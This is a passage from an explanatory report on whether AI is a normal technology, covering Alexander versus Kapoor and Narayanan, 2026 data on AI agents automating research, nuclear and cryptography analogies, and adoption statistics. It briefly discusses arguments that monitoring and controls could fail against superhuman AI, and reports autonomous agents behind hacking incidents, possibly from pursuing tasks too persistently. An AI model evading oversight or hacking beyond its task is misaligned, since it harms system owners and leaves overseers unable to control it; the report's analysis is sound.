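| AI agent, late 2026 | Yes, often for hours | Yes | Yes | In part, under human direction |

AI agents are new because they combine abilities that people have previously encountered only separately. That makes the dynamo a poor precedent for some questions, such as who should pay when an agent does harm, but courts and parliaments can draw on their long experience with animals and companies.

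### Alexander's argument that AI is abnormal

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, considers the last column of the table the most important. In 2025 he answered Kapoor and Narayanan in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He expects recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years, with AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster. He thinks this loop would end with systems so capable that earlier judgments about what AI cannot do would no longer matter.

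Whether such a loop speeds up depends on what else changes as it runs. Suppose a laboratory needs 12 months to make its first advance, and each advance makes its researchers, human or artificial, 1.5 times as fast. The table shows how many months each advance would take under three assumptions.

| Advance | Research gets no harder | Each advance needs 60% more work than the last | Two months of each advance cannot be shortened |
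|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 8 | 12.8 | 8.7 |
| 3rd | 5.3 | 13.7 | 6.4 |
| 4th | 3.6 | 14.6 | 5.0 |
| 5th | 2.4 | 15.5 | 4.0 |

If research gets no harder, any number of advances can fit into three years. If each advance takes 60 percent more work than the last, progress slows even though AI is improving AI. If every advance includes two months that nobody can shorten, such as time to train a large model, progress speeds up a great deal but never exceeds six advances a year. Alexander's argument doesn't depend on the first case being exactly right, as long as the loop runs fast enough, for long enough, to produce AI far more capable than people.

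Alexander also thinks that the slow spread of earlier technologies is weak evidence about this loop, because the first users would be the AI companies themselves. They know the technology better than anyone, and few regulations stop them from using a new model as soon as it is ready. He argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, even if hospitals may hesitate for decades, and he names governments and armed forces as the next most important adopters. AI also resembles a human assistant closely enough that a lawyer can start consulting it without the firm deciding to adopt it.

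This argument is convincing about the companies but less so about everyone else. Alexander suggests the companies could use superintelligence to remove later obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. That step needs more than capable AI, because an official might still turn down an excellent argument.

Kapoor and Narayanan used self-driving cars to argue that AI can learn only slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. Alexander replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some after only ten or twenty hours of practice. The cars took two decades because their software learned much less from each hour of driving, and he sees no reason why AI should stay that inefficient or why human efficiency should be its limit. The comparison somewhat overstates how quickly teenagers learn, since they have spent sixteen years seeing and moving before their first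 lesson. But it still shows that slow learning can be due to the learner rather than the task.

He makes a similar point about forecasting and persuasion, where Kapoor and Narayanan think trained people are already near the limit of what anyone could achieve. The best forecasters of one generation have repeatedly lost to the next generation's people or methods, so an observer in 1980 who thought the leading pundits had reached the limit would have been wrong. This record is a good reason to expect some room for improvement, but it doesn't show how much, and Alexander concedes that forecasting may have little left.

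The two sides agree that AI will take over AI research gradually, but Alexander argues that gradual change can still be dangerously steep. He compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which nobody should try to ski down even though each point is only slightly higher than the next.

Alexander's argument about safety follows most directly from the claim that AI is not a tool. Kapoor and Narayanan want to control AI with monitoring and restricted access, much as companies protect themselves from fraudulent emails. Alexander notes that a company can trust its spam filter not to be working for the fraudsters, whereas an intelligence agency has to worry about its officers' loyalty as well as the security of its passwords. He thinks ordinary controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability, but expects them to fail against systems far beyond it.

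### The reply that people grow more capable too

Kapoor and Narayanan reject the picture of human ability behind these arguments. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that people today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet can change the planet's climate, because their knowledge and mastery of tools have grown. They think that since AI is one of those tools, it makes little sense to compare an AI system with an unaided human brain. The proper comparison is with people using AI, whose abilities improve whenever AI does.

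*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* applies this to forecasting, arguing that better polls and training, which may be partly due to AI, will help human forecasters as well as machines. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore accept that forecasting records will keep being broken, and deny only that AI alone will far outperform people who use AI.

They allow for exceptions where speed is decisive. In chess, a person working with a program can hardly do better than accept its moves. In a nuclear reactor, narrow automatic systems handle whatever has to happen fast, while human operators stay in charge of the plant. They expect most work to be more like running a reactor than playing chess, with people increasingly employed to specify tasks and supervise AI.

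The guide's reply also separates capability from power, which it defines as the ability to change one's surroundings. It accepts that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely. But a system does not gain a bank account or a laboratory by redesigning itself, because people grant those things and can refuse. The guide therefore treats recursive self-improvement as a side issue.

Chess shows how the first half of this reply could fail. For some years after a computer beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, strong players working with programs could beat programs alone. Then the programs improved until the human players could no longer help them. A manager who could no longer tell an AI's good plans from its bad ones would be in the same position, with formal authority but no useful way to exercise it. The second half of the reply depends on people withholding access, which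 they may not do if granting it is profitable.

### What AI agents did in 2026

Reports that recursive self-improvement has begun often depend on the definition of the term. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses it for any process by which AI speeds up the development of later AI, which is plainly happening. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves it for a system that designs and builds its successor with no human help, and nobody has reported such a system.

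OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, unaided, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents were much better at monitoring training runs (79 percent) than at writing the code that serves models to users (25 percent).

These figures show only that agents choose their own steps on work assigned to them. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) notes that part of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over. When OpenAI's researchers named central ideas behind the training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited all of them to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some described developing ideas in conversation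 with the company's coding agent.

A 46 percent success rate on single tasks also means a much lower success rate on projects that require several tasks to be completed. If a project consisted of five such tasks with independent outcomes, agents would complete all five unaided about 2 percent of the time, compared with about 0.06 percent at the March rate. The project would still need people, but doubling the success rate on single tasks would have raised the chance of completing all five about thirtyfold.

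Ramez Naam, a critic of forecasts of rapid change, draws the opposite lesson from OpenAI's data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he finds that the length of tasks agents can complete at least 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* had projected.

Deciding which experiment to run next would be stronger evidence of autonomy than finishing a piece of code, but agents are not yet good at it. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents struggle with research judgment and planning experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. According to Fortune (2026), a person also had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours.

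Evidence about the pace of progress is more dramatic but less relevant to autonomy. OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any specialised training, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, calculated that the loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

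AI's own research is not necessarily the cause. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI mainly credits long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly credits automation. The measure is also a weak guide to what AI can do alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though models learned to reason at length during that time.

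METR looked for the cause more directly in an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, that AI assistance probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and that people still directed the research. Staff who used the best internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. If they were right, something else must have limited progress to a doubling. METR expected no serious bottleneck in the following 12 months, but was not confident. Outsiders cannot fully check its reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

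The Indian Express reports that autonomous AI agents were also behind several high-profile hacking incidents earlier in 2026. A thermostat could not do this, because breaking into a computer system usually requires trying other routes when the obvious one is closed. The incidents are weaker evidence that agents have goals of their own, since an agent may hack a system because a person told it to or because it pursued an assigned task too persistently.

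Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all the leading AI companies to slow development voluntarily. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, but Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump disagreed with it. The response shows how hard it may be for people to use the control that Kapoor and Narayanan say they have.

### What the two sides agree on

In November 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan published a joint statement with three *AI 2027* authors in Asterisk, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Much of their agreement depends on the idea of strong artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Both sides accept that AI will be a normal technology, and mostly a tool, until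 strong AGI exists. They also agree that if strong AGI were developed and put to use within a decade, the result would not be normal at all.

The two sides also agree on many policies. Nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably act as people intend, so the signatories want people to treat every AI system as possibly unsafe and to keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own. They also want companies to disclose more, because rapid, secret improvement in AI would be dangerous, though the two sides disagree about how likely it is.

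Some of the shared description is now out of date. The signatories expected AI before strong AGI to be unable to work alone for long periods, and thought AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Agents now work alone for long stretches, and The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI's models have answered a series of long-standing mathematical questions, although people posed them. Either strong AGI is closer than the signatories thought, or AI can stop being merely a tool well before strong AGI arrives.

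They still disagree about safety. Kapoor and Narayanan think controls such as monitoring will keep working as AI improves, while *AI 2027* predicts that these controls will fail against strong AGI unless the AGI also shares human aims.

They disagree mainly about how AI could reach that level. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, and expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI has fully automated AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. They argue that no company can build strong AGI inside a laboratory because the system would have to learn from real use, so even a company with a million AI researchers would have to wait for customers, courts and hospitals to supply that experience.

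## The view that AI resembles nuclear weapons

Many people who expect AI to become dangerously powerful compare it with the atomic bomb. Scientists foresaw the danger of the bomb, rival states raced to build it anyway, and governments then set up special institutions to control it. According to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), this comparison has prevailed over dozens of others and now appears throughout government rhetoric, policy debates and news coverage of AI.

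### From fission to inspection

Chemists in Berlin found the first signs of nuclear fission, the splitting of the atomic nucleus, in December 1938. Aidinoff and Kaiser recount in *We've Been Here Before* that by the autumn of 1939, scientists in at least five countries had raised the possibility of a weapon with their governments. The physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing on fission. Some refused. Others agreed, but the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov noticed that a leading American journal was carrying fewer papers on the subject, concluded that his suspicions were right, and pressed his own government harder.

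After the American wartime Manhattan Project produced the first atomic bombs, many scientists called for international control. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* recalls that *One World or None*, a 1946 collection of their warnings, became a bestseller. Suspicion between the United States and the Soviet Union ended the early attempts. Governments later settled for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which aimed to stop more states from getting the bomb.

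These arrangements worked better than most people expected. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever built them (Vermeer 2024, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*), and one of those, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though the risk remains.

The best case for the comparison rests on incentives rather than physical resemblance. La Nación's *Qué tienen en común la IA y el proyecto Manhattan* explains these incentives with the prisoner's dilemma, a game that two mathematicians at RAND devised in 1950. Suppose two states can each race to build dangerous AI or hold back, and each scores the result from 0 (worst) to 4 (best).

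| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

Whatever B does, A gains a point by racing, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 point each, although each would get 3 if both held back. If inspectors could detect A's racing early enough for B to catch up, racing alone might be worth only 2 to A, and A would do better to hold back as long as B did. An AI treaty with such inspections would require less trust between rivals, but only if there were something inspectors could check.

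The history of nuclear weapons has inspired opposite AI policies. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI first, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright later called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has instead suggested an international agency like the IAEA. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause AI development until a federal agency had written rules. Offenders could face twenty years in prison, a penalty copied from the law on unauthorised nuclear weapons. People who want to win the race look to the Manhattan Project, while those who want to stop it look to the founding of the IAEA in 1957 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, so the comparison alone gives no reason to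 prefer either policy.

### Uranium and chips

Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent of the isotope that a bomb needs. Most reactors run on fuel with 3 to 5 percent, while a weapon typically uses about 90 percent. Raising the share requires specialised plants, where inspectors can measure the output.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no physical bottleneck of this kind. The core techniques are well known, and a rival state can match the best systems within months. Even with such a bottleneck, preventing the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, so they expect a similar effort for AI to cost a great deal and keep failing.

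Advanced chips are the most obvious equivalent of uranium for AI. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of them, in data centres that use too much electricity to hide easily. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of these chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits on them. The United States already restricts chip exports, and governments could in principle license and inspect the largest data centres, as the IAEA inspects enrichment plants. Kapoor and Narayanan accept export controls as a modest way to keep a lead. They think the controls do far less to stop dangerous abilities from spreading, partly because some developers publish their models for anyone to download.

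Chips also differ from uranium because the number needed to train a given model keeps falling. The IAEA's rule of thumb for one bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and the physics behind that figure does not change. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, and that better methods cut the number to a third each year. After four years, about 1,200 chips would be enough. Inspectors would have to watch ever smaller data centres, and Vermeer warns that controlling hardware may become impossible if ordinary computers are enough. The need for chips therefore constrains whoever first builds a new model much more than those who follow.

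### A state secret and a company's product

The American government owned the Manhattan Project's results. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, whole categories of nuclear information were secret from the moment anyone produced them, and the government had a monopoly on the materials for a bomb. Companies could not develop nuclear power independently until Congress loosened the law in 1954.

AI companies own their models and mostly decide for themselves when to release them. Gibbons compares their chief executives with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, because in both cases one person's decision could harm millions. But a launch kills people directly, whereas a released model does harm only when someone misuses it later. Selling such a capability to the public also has no nuclear equivalent.

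Governments have begun to get involved before AI models are released. *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (R&D World, 2026) describes an American order of June 2026 that asks developers for voluntary access to certain models up to 30 days before they share them with other trusted partners. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Much of this review is secret, unlike the government's 1946 powers over atomic energy, which Congress set out in a public law.

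Secrecy did not work especially well for the bomb. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union built its own weapons within a few years. Aidinoff and Kaiser add that American officials used classification to silence critics, and that excessive secrecy arguably sped up the arms race.

Restricting AI would also deprive ordinary people of much more than restricting bombs did. Governments could offer reactors to countries that gave up nuclear weapons, because reactor fuel and bomb material are measurably different. More than a billion people use AI, and the same model is often both useful and dangerous. For example, Mozilla fixed 271 security flaws in its Firefox browser with a restricted Anthropic model, but a criminal could have used the same model to look for flaws to exploit.

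### Tooze on who pays

The historian Adam Tooze argues that AI differs from the bomb in its political economy, meaning who funds the technology and who profits from it. *Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026), an issue of the newsletter Chartbook, summarises a column he published in the Financial Times the day before. He credits a colleague with the example that a decision to wind down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market.

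In his column, Tooze contrasts the scientists, soldiers and officials of the Manhattan Project with the businesspeople now leading AI development, who have enormous conflicts of interest. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warn of existential risk, people suspect them of wanting regulations that would protect their companies from competitors. Tooze thinks comparisons with the Manhattan Project give a flattering and falsely reassuring picture of this situation.

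He identifies a serious obstacle to any pause. The AI industry spends the equivalent of the Manhattan Project's total cost every 19 days, by La Nación's estimate, and investors expect a return. But the bomb was also hard to stop, even though the project was publicly owned. American scientists began the work largely because they feared a German bomb, yet the project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. That July, Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on cities without warning, but the petition never reached him.

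Tooze's contrast is also weaker for the arms race that followed. His column cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996. Much of it went to private contractors, who worked to keep Washington alarmed. Rival governments still signed arms control treaties in those years, so private profit from a dangerous technology does not rule out controlling it. However, governments were the contractors' only customers and could cancel orders.

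### RAND's four cases

In a study for RAND, Vermeer weighs the nuclear analogy for AI against three alternatives. The study examines how governments, companies and scientists handled the four technologies, and which features shaped the results.

| Technology | Security or safety risks | Military and civilian uses | Hard to compete in developing it | Physical parts that governments can control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
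| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption products | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering (1970s) | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Vermeer concludes that parts of the nuclear model could suit AI that threatens broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical things that governments can monitor. Rivals would also have to agree on the danger, and in 2024 Vermeer doubted that speculative risks could produce that agreement. An "IAEA for AI" would need to share the benefits widely enough that other countries did not feel they had to build their own systems.

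If AI turned out to pose little risk, the internet would be a better model, with private bodies setting most of the standards. For AI that is dangerous but cheap to build, Vermeer leans towards genetic engineering as the model. In the mid-1970s, biologists paused certain experiments until they had agreed on safety rules, and laboratories widely observed the pause. A 2023 call for a pause in AI development had no such effect, and many of its signatories ignored it.

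This scheme is difficult to apply because one AI model can fit different cases at different times. While a company is training it, the model depends on scarce chips and a lot of money, much like a nuclear programme. Once someone publishes or steals the finished model, it is a file that others can copy, and controlling it is much more like controlling encryption software. Vermeer calls the history of encryption a cautionary tale.

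### The NSA and the cryptographers, 1975–1982

Until the 1970s, American cryptography belonged almost entirely to the government. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, feared that open research would help other governments strengthen their codes and attack those of the United States.

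Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, describes the dispute that followed. In 1977 an NSA employee warned a society of engineers that papers at its upcoming symposium might break arms export law. The society went ahead, and professors presented some of their students' papers so that the presenters would have their universities' legal backing. A Senate committee found that the employee had acted on his own, though Vermeer attributes the warning to the NSA. Soon afterwards, the Patent Office ordered the computer scientist George Davida to keep an encryption device secret or risk two years in prison. It withdrew the order in 1978 after protests.

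The NSA tried and failed to get a law limiting publication, according to The Encryption Compendium. In 1980 a study group of academics and the NSA's general counsel considered compulsory review of papers and rejected it, partly because the members could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. They proposed a voluntary system instead:

1. The author sends a paper to the NSA and to a journal at the same time.
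2. The NSA returns it promptly and explains, as far as it can, any changes or delay it wants.
3. An author who disagrees can appeal to five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
4. The author and the journal remain free to ignore the result.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two. It resolved both cases with the authors. Davida, the study group's only dissenter, feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory control. The NSA, by contrast, worried that a "blockbuster" paper might reach print before anyone could stop it. Wallerstein doubted that other fields could copy the system, because the NSA understood cryptographers' work unusually well and the field had only a few dozen researchers.

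As banks and online shops came to need strong encryption, the government kept restricting its export, and companies increasingly saw the NSA as an opponent. Vermeer finds that determined users abroad got strong encryption anyway, while American software firms probably lost business. The weaker versions made for export left security holes that researchers were still finding in 2023.

### The NSA and the AI companies, 2026

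In early December 2026, news organisations reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes an exception for tightly defined teams that coordinate closely with the agency. VandeHei traces the request to private talks that began in the summer, when the companies told the government that their models were progressing much faster than expected. The companies had not broken the encryption in question, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some officials feared that China might steal the work.

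In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat and do not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods. They plan to finish moving their systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027.

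The statement does not mention a pause, and argues that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) says this appears to confirm that the companies are still running tests. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the laboratories complied.

| | Around 1980 | 2026 |
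|---|---|---|
| Who did the research | A few dozen academics | Staff at a few companies, with unreleased AI models |
| What the NSA sought | A chance to review papers before publication | A pause in the research itself, outside small teams |
| Right of appeal | A five-member committee | None made public |
| Known result | Two objections to about 46 papers | Findings withheld; compliance with the pause unclear |

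The conditions that made voluntary review workable around 1980 mostly hold again. The NSA still has the expertise to judge the work and now has even fewer organisations to deal with. The companies reported their findings promptly, which suggests cooperation does not always need a law. However, the blockbuster problem has grown, because a model that finds one weakness can then look for others much faster than a few dozen academics could.

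The earlier episode is also a reason to doubt that secrecy can last. A mathematical weakness is knowledge, so nobody can lock it up like uranium, and two companies have already found such weaknesses independently. Rivals may also learn from the announcement itself that there is something to find, much as the missing fission papers helped Kurchatov. A pause could still be worthwhile if it gave banks, governments and hospitals time to replace vulnerable encryption. Nuclear secrecy rarely offered a similar benefit, because no country could upgrade its cities to make them safe from the bomb.

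## Whether AI is being adopted faster than earlier technologies

Proponents of the normal-technology view expect AI to take decades to change the economy, while those who think it breaks the pattern of earlier technologies expect it to take years. Four years after the release of ChatGPT, there is enough evidence to start testing these forecasts. AI has reached a billion people sooner than any earlier general-purpose technology, but most workers use it for only a small part of their jobs, if at all.

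### Two centuries of adoption lags

The usual benchmark is *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which covers 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries. It found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. An earlier draft (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) put the average at 47 years and the median at 35. The average is higher because it includes some very slow cases.

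Few countries recorded when they adopted a technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how its use later grew. Use of a new technology climbs steeply at first and then more slowly, so a country where it is still climbing steeply probably started late. This method dates the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. But in almost a third of cases it dated adoption to more than ten years before the technology was invented, and Comin and Hobijn discarded those results.

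Newer technologies have spread much faster than older ones. On average, a technology invented ten years after another had a 4.3-year shorter adoption lag, the time between invention and adoption. Lags were already shrinking at about this rate before 1950, so computers did not start the trend. Comin and Hobijn point out that the trend cannot continue forever. Personal computers, which date from 1973, had a lag of about 14 years, so at the same rate the lag would reach zero for technologies invented around 2005 and be negative for later ones.

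In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) extended the work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. They also estimated how intensively developing economies use each technology once they have it, compared with advanced economies.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) | Intensity of use in developing economies (advanced = 100) |
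|---|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 | 74 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 81 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135 |

The internet arrived within six years, but developing economies use it less than half as intensively as rich ones. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries have been catching up in how soon they adopt technologies but falling further behind in how much they use them. They attribute the widening of the income gap in the twentieth century to this growing difference in use.

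The figures for 4G count people who live within range of a network, whether or not they use it, so they are less informative than they look. The length of a lag also depends heavily on the starting date. Solar power's lag is measured from the first silicon cell, which was far too expensive for ordinary use. AI's lag would be more than sixty years if measured from the first neural networks in the 1950s, but less than four if measured from ChatGPT.

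### Users, hours and revenue

According to Sam Altman, ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025 (Willison, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, 2025). CTV News reports that OpenAI passed a billion active users in 2026, somewhat later than it had hoped. By 29 September, OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in total, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

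Generative AI reached 40 percent of American adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while personal computers reached 20 percent within three. Most of the AI users already had a phone and an internet connection, and the basic service is free. Buying a personal computer in the early 1980s was a much bigger decision. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the normal-technology essay, quotes Kapoor and Narayanan's objection that the comparison ignores both the price of a computer and the hours people spent using it. They think AI may well have spread more slowly than personal computers if adoption is measured in hours of use.

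Surveys of American workers now cover hours as well as users. The polling company Gallup asks how often people use AI at work, and Fortune (2026) and Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) report its results. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run a separate quarterly survey of generative AI use. The figures below come from Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) and The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*.

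| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use AI in their jobs (Gallup) | 21% (2023) | 52% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Workers who use AI every day (Gallup) | 12% (autumn 2025) | 15% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | 33% (August 2024) | 45% (May 2026) |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% (third quarter of 2024) | 39.2% (second quarter of 2026) |
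| Share of all work hours in which it helps | 4.1% (same period) | 6.3% (same period) |
| Share of all work hours it saves | 1.6% (same period) | 2.2% (same period) |

Every measure has risen. About half of American workers now use AI, but averaged over users and non-users, it saves only about 2% of working time, or some 53 minutes in a 40-hour week. The workers estimated the savings themselves, so the amount is uncertain, though the trend is probably more reliable.

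A smaller share of firms than of workers say they have adopted AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) reports that about 18 percent of American firms had adopted it by the end of 2025, when about 41 percent of workers were using generative AI for their jobs. The two figures are compatible because most firms are small, but some of the difference may come from employees who use a chatbot even though their employer hasn't changed anything.

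Revenue suggests that adoption is deeper. Arutz Sheva's *OpenAI משנה כיוון* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue is approaching $70 billion. It was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, so it has more than tripled in under a year, while the number of weekly users has grown by about half since October 2025. People and companies that pay for AI must be buying much more of it. Much of the money probably comes from a minority of heavy users, for whom OpenAI introduced a $500-a-month plan in September.

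### Deployment and diffusion

Kapoor and Narayanan object to most claims of rapid adoption, arguing that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can deploy a capability in a day by making it available, but diffusion depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what.

A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, much sooner than Facebook, Netflix or Spotify. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points out that social networks are of little use until a user's friends have joined, that Netflix began as a paid service with few titles, and that Spotify was initially invitation-only. Two months is also too short for people to reorganise their work. The guide makes a similar criticism of a survey in which most American doctors said they used AI, because many of the uses were mundane, such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent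 of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

Their most striking example, the tiny share of ChatGPT users who used its "thinking" models on a given day, was soon out of date. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, switches to longer thinking automatically, and the guide acknowledges that this raised use dramatically. Altman said within days that the daily share had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent among free users, and from 7 to 24 percent among subscribers to the standard paid plan. Use rose because OpenAI had made it unnecessary for users to choose a model, so at least some of the delay came from the design of the product and was easy to remove.

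Few of OpenAI's users use its most capable tools. Arutz Sheva reports that about 35 million people a week use the company's professional work tools, or roughly 3 percent of its 1.2 billion users. Earlier in 2026, about one in eighteen of its weekly users paid for a subscription (50 million of more than 900 million).

The best evidence on how deeply workers have adopted AI comes from *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), by Bick, Blandin and colleagues. They showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they performed and which AI regularly helped with. They call the pattern they found "widespread but shallow". In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI, but very few tasks were done with AI by even half of the workers who performed them, and none by more than 70 percent.

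How well AI suits a job only partly explains how many workers use it. Given what AI can do, 61 percent of medical secretaries would be expected to use it, but only 17 percent do. For receptionists, the figures are 54 and 8 percent. Confidential records and fixed procedures probably discourage use in these jobs. Special education teachers, who have more freedom to decide how they work, use AI almost twice as much as expected. These figures are rough because the sample is spread over hundreds of occupations, but the contrast fits Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that many obstacles lie outside the technology. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that adoption in Europe and the United States is closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage AI use.

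Bick and colleagues also found that people doing the same work differ widely in their use of AI. The task explains only 11 percent of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it, while the task and the worker together explain 44 percent. Age, sex, race and education explain little of the difference between workers.

One explanation is that people have to learn to use AI, and that what they learn in one task carries over to others. Workers perform 4.7 tasks on average, and those who had used AI for at least six months used it for 0.4 more of them than newer users did. This could simply mean that enthusiasts started earlier. Bick and colleagues therefore looked at workers whose other tasks were ones people often use AI for. When having such tasks raised a worker's use of AI in them by ten percentage points, the worker became five to seven points more likely to use it for the remaining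 task too. The result still depends on the assumption that enthusiasts do not seek out jobs with such tasks, and they could not use the survey to test this within narrowly defined occupations.

If learning carries over in this way, today's beginners will use AI more deeply as they gain experience, even if AI does not improve. That supports the normal-technology account of how diffusion works, but the learning seems to take months rather than decades. The slower obstacles would then be those that practice cannot remove, like the medical secretary's confidential records and fixed procedures.

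### Agents and the rewriting of old software

The strongest reply to Kapoor and Narayanan is that agents may do much of the adapting themselves. *Lab vs. Life* notes that firms had to restructure jobs to suit earlier technologies, whereas a sufficiently flexible AI might adapt to existing jobs. Early adopters could then take business from other firms, much as Uber took business from taxi companies while ignoring the rules those companies had to follow. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced agents called Dots, which have their own computers in the cloud, can connect to more than 4,000 applications, and keep working towards a goal when nobody is talking to them. A manager using one must state a goal and grant access, but does not need to learn much about prompting.

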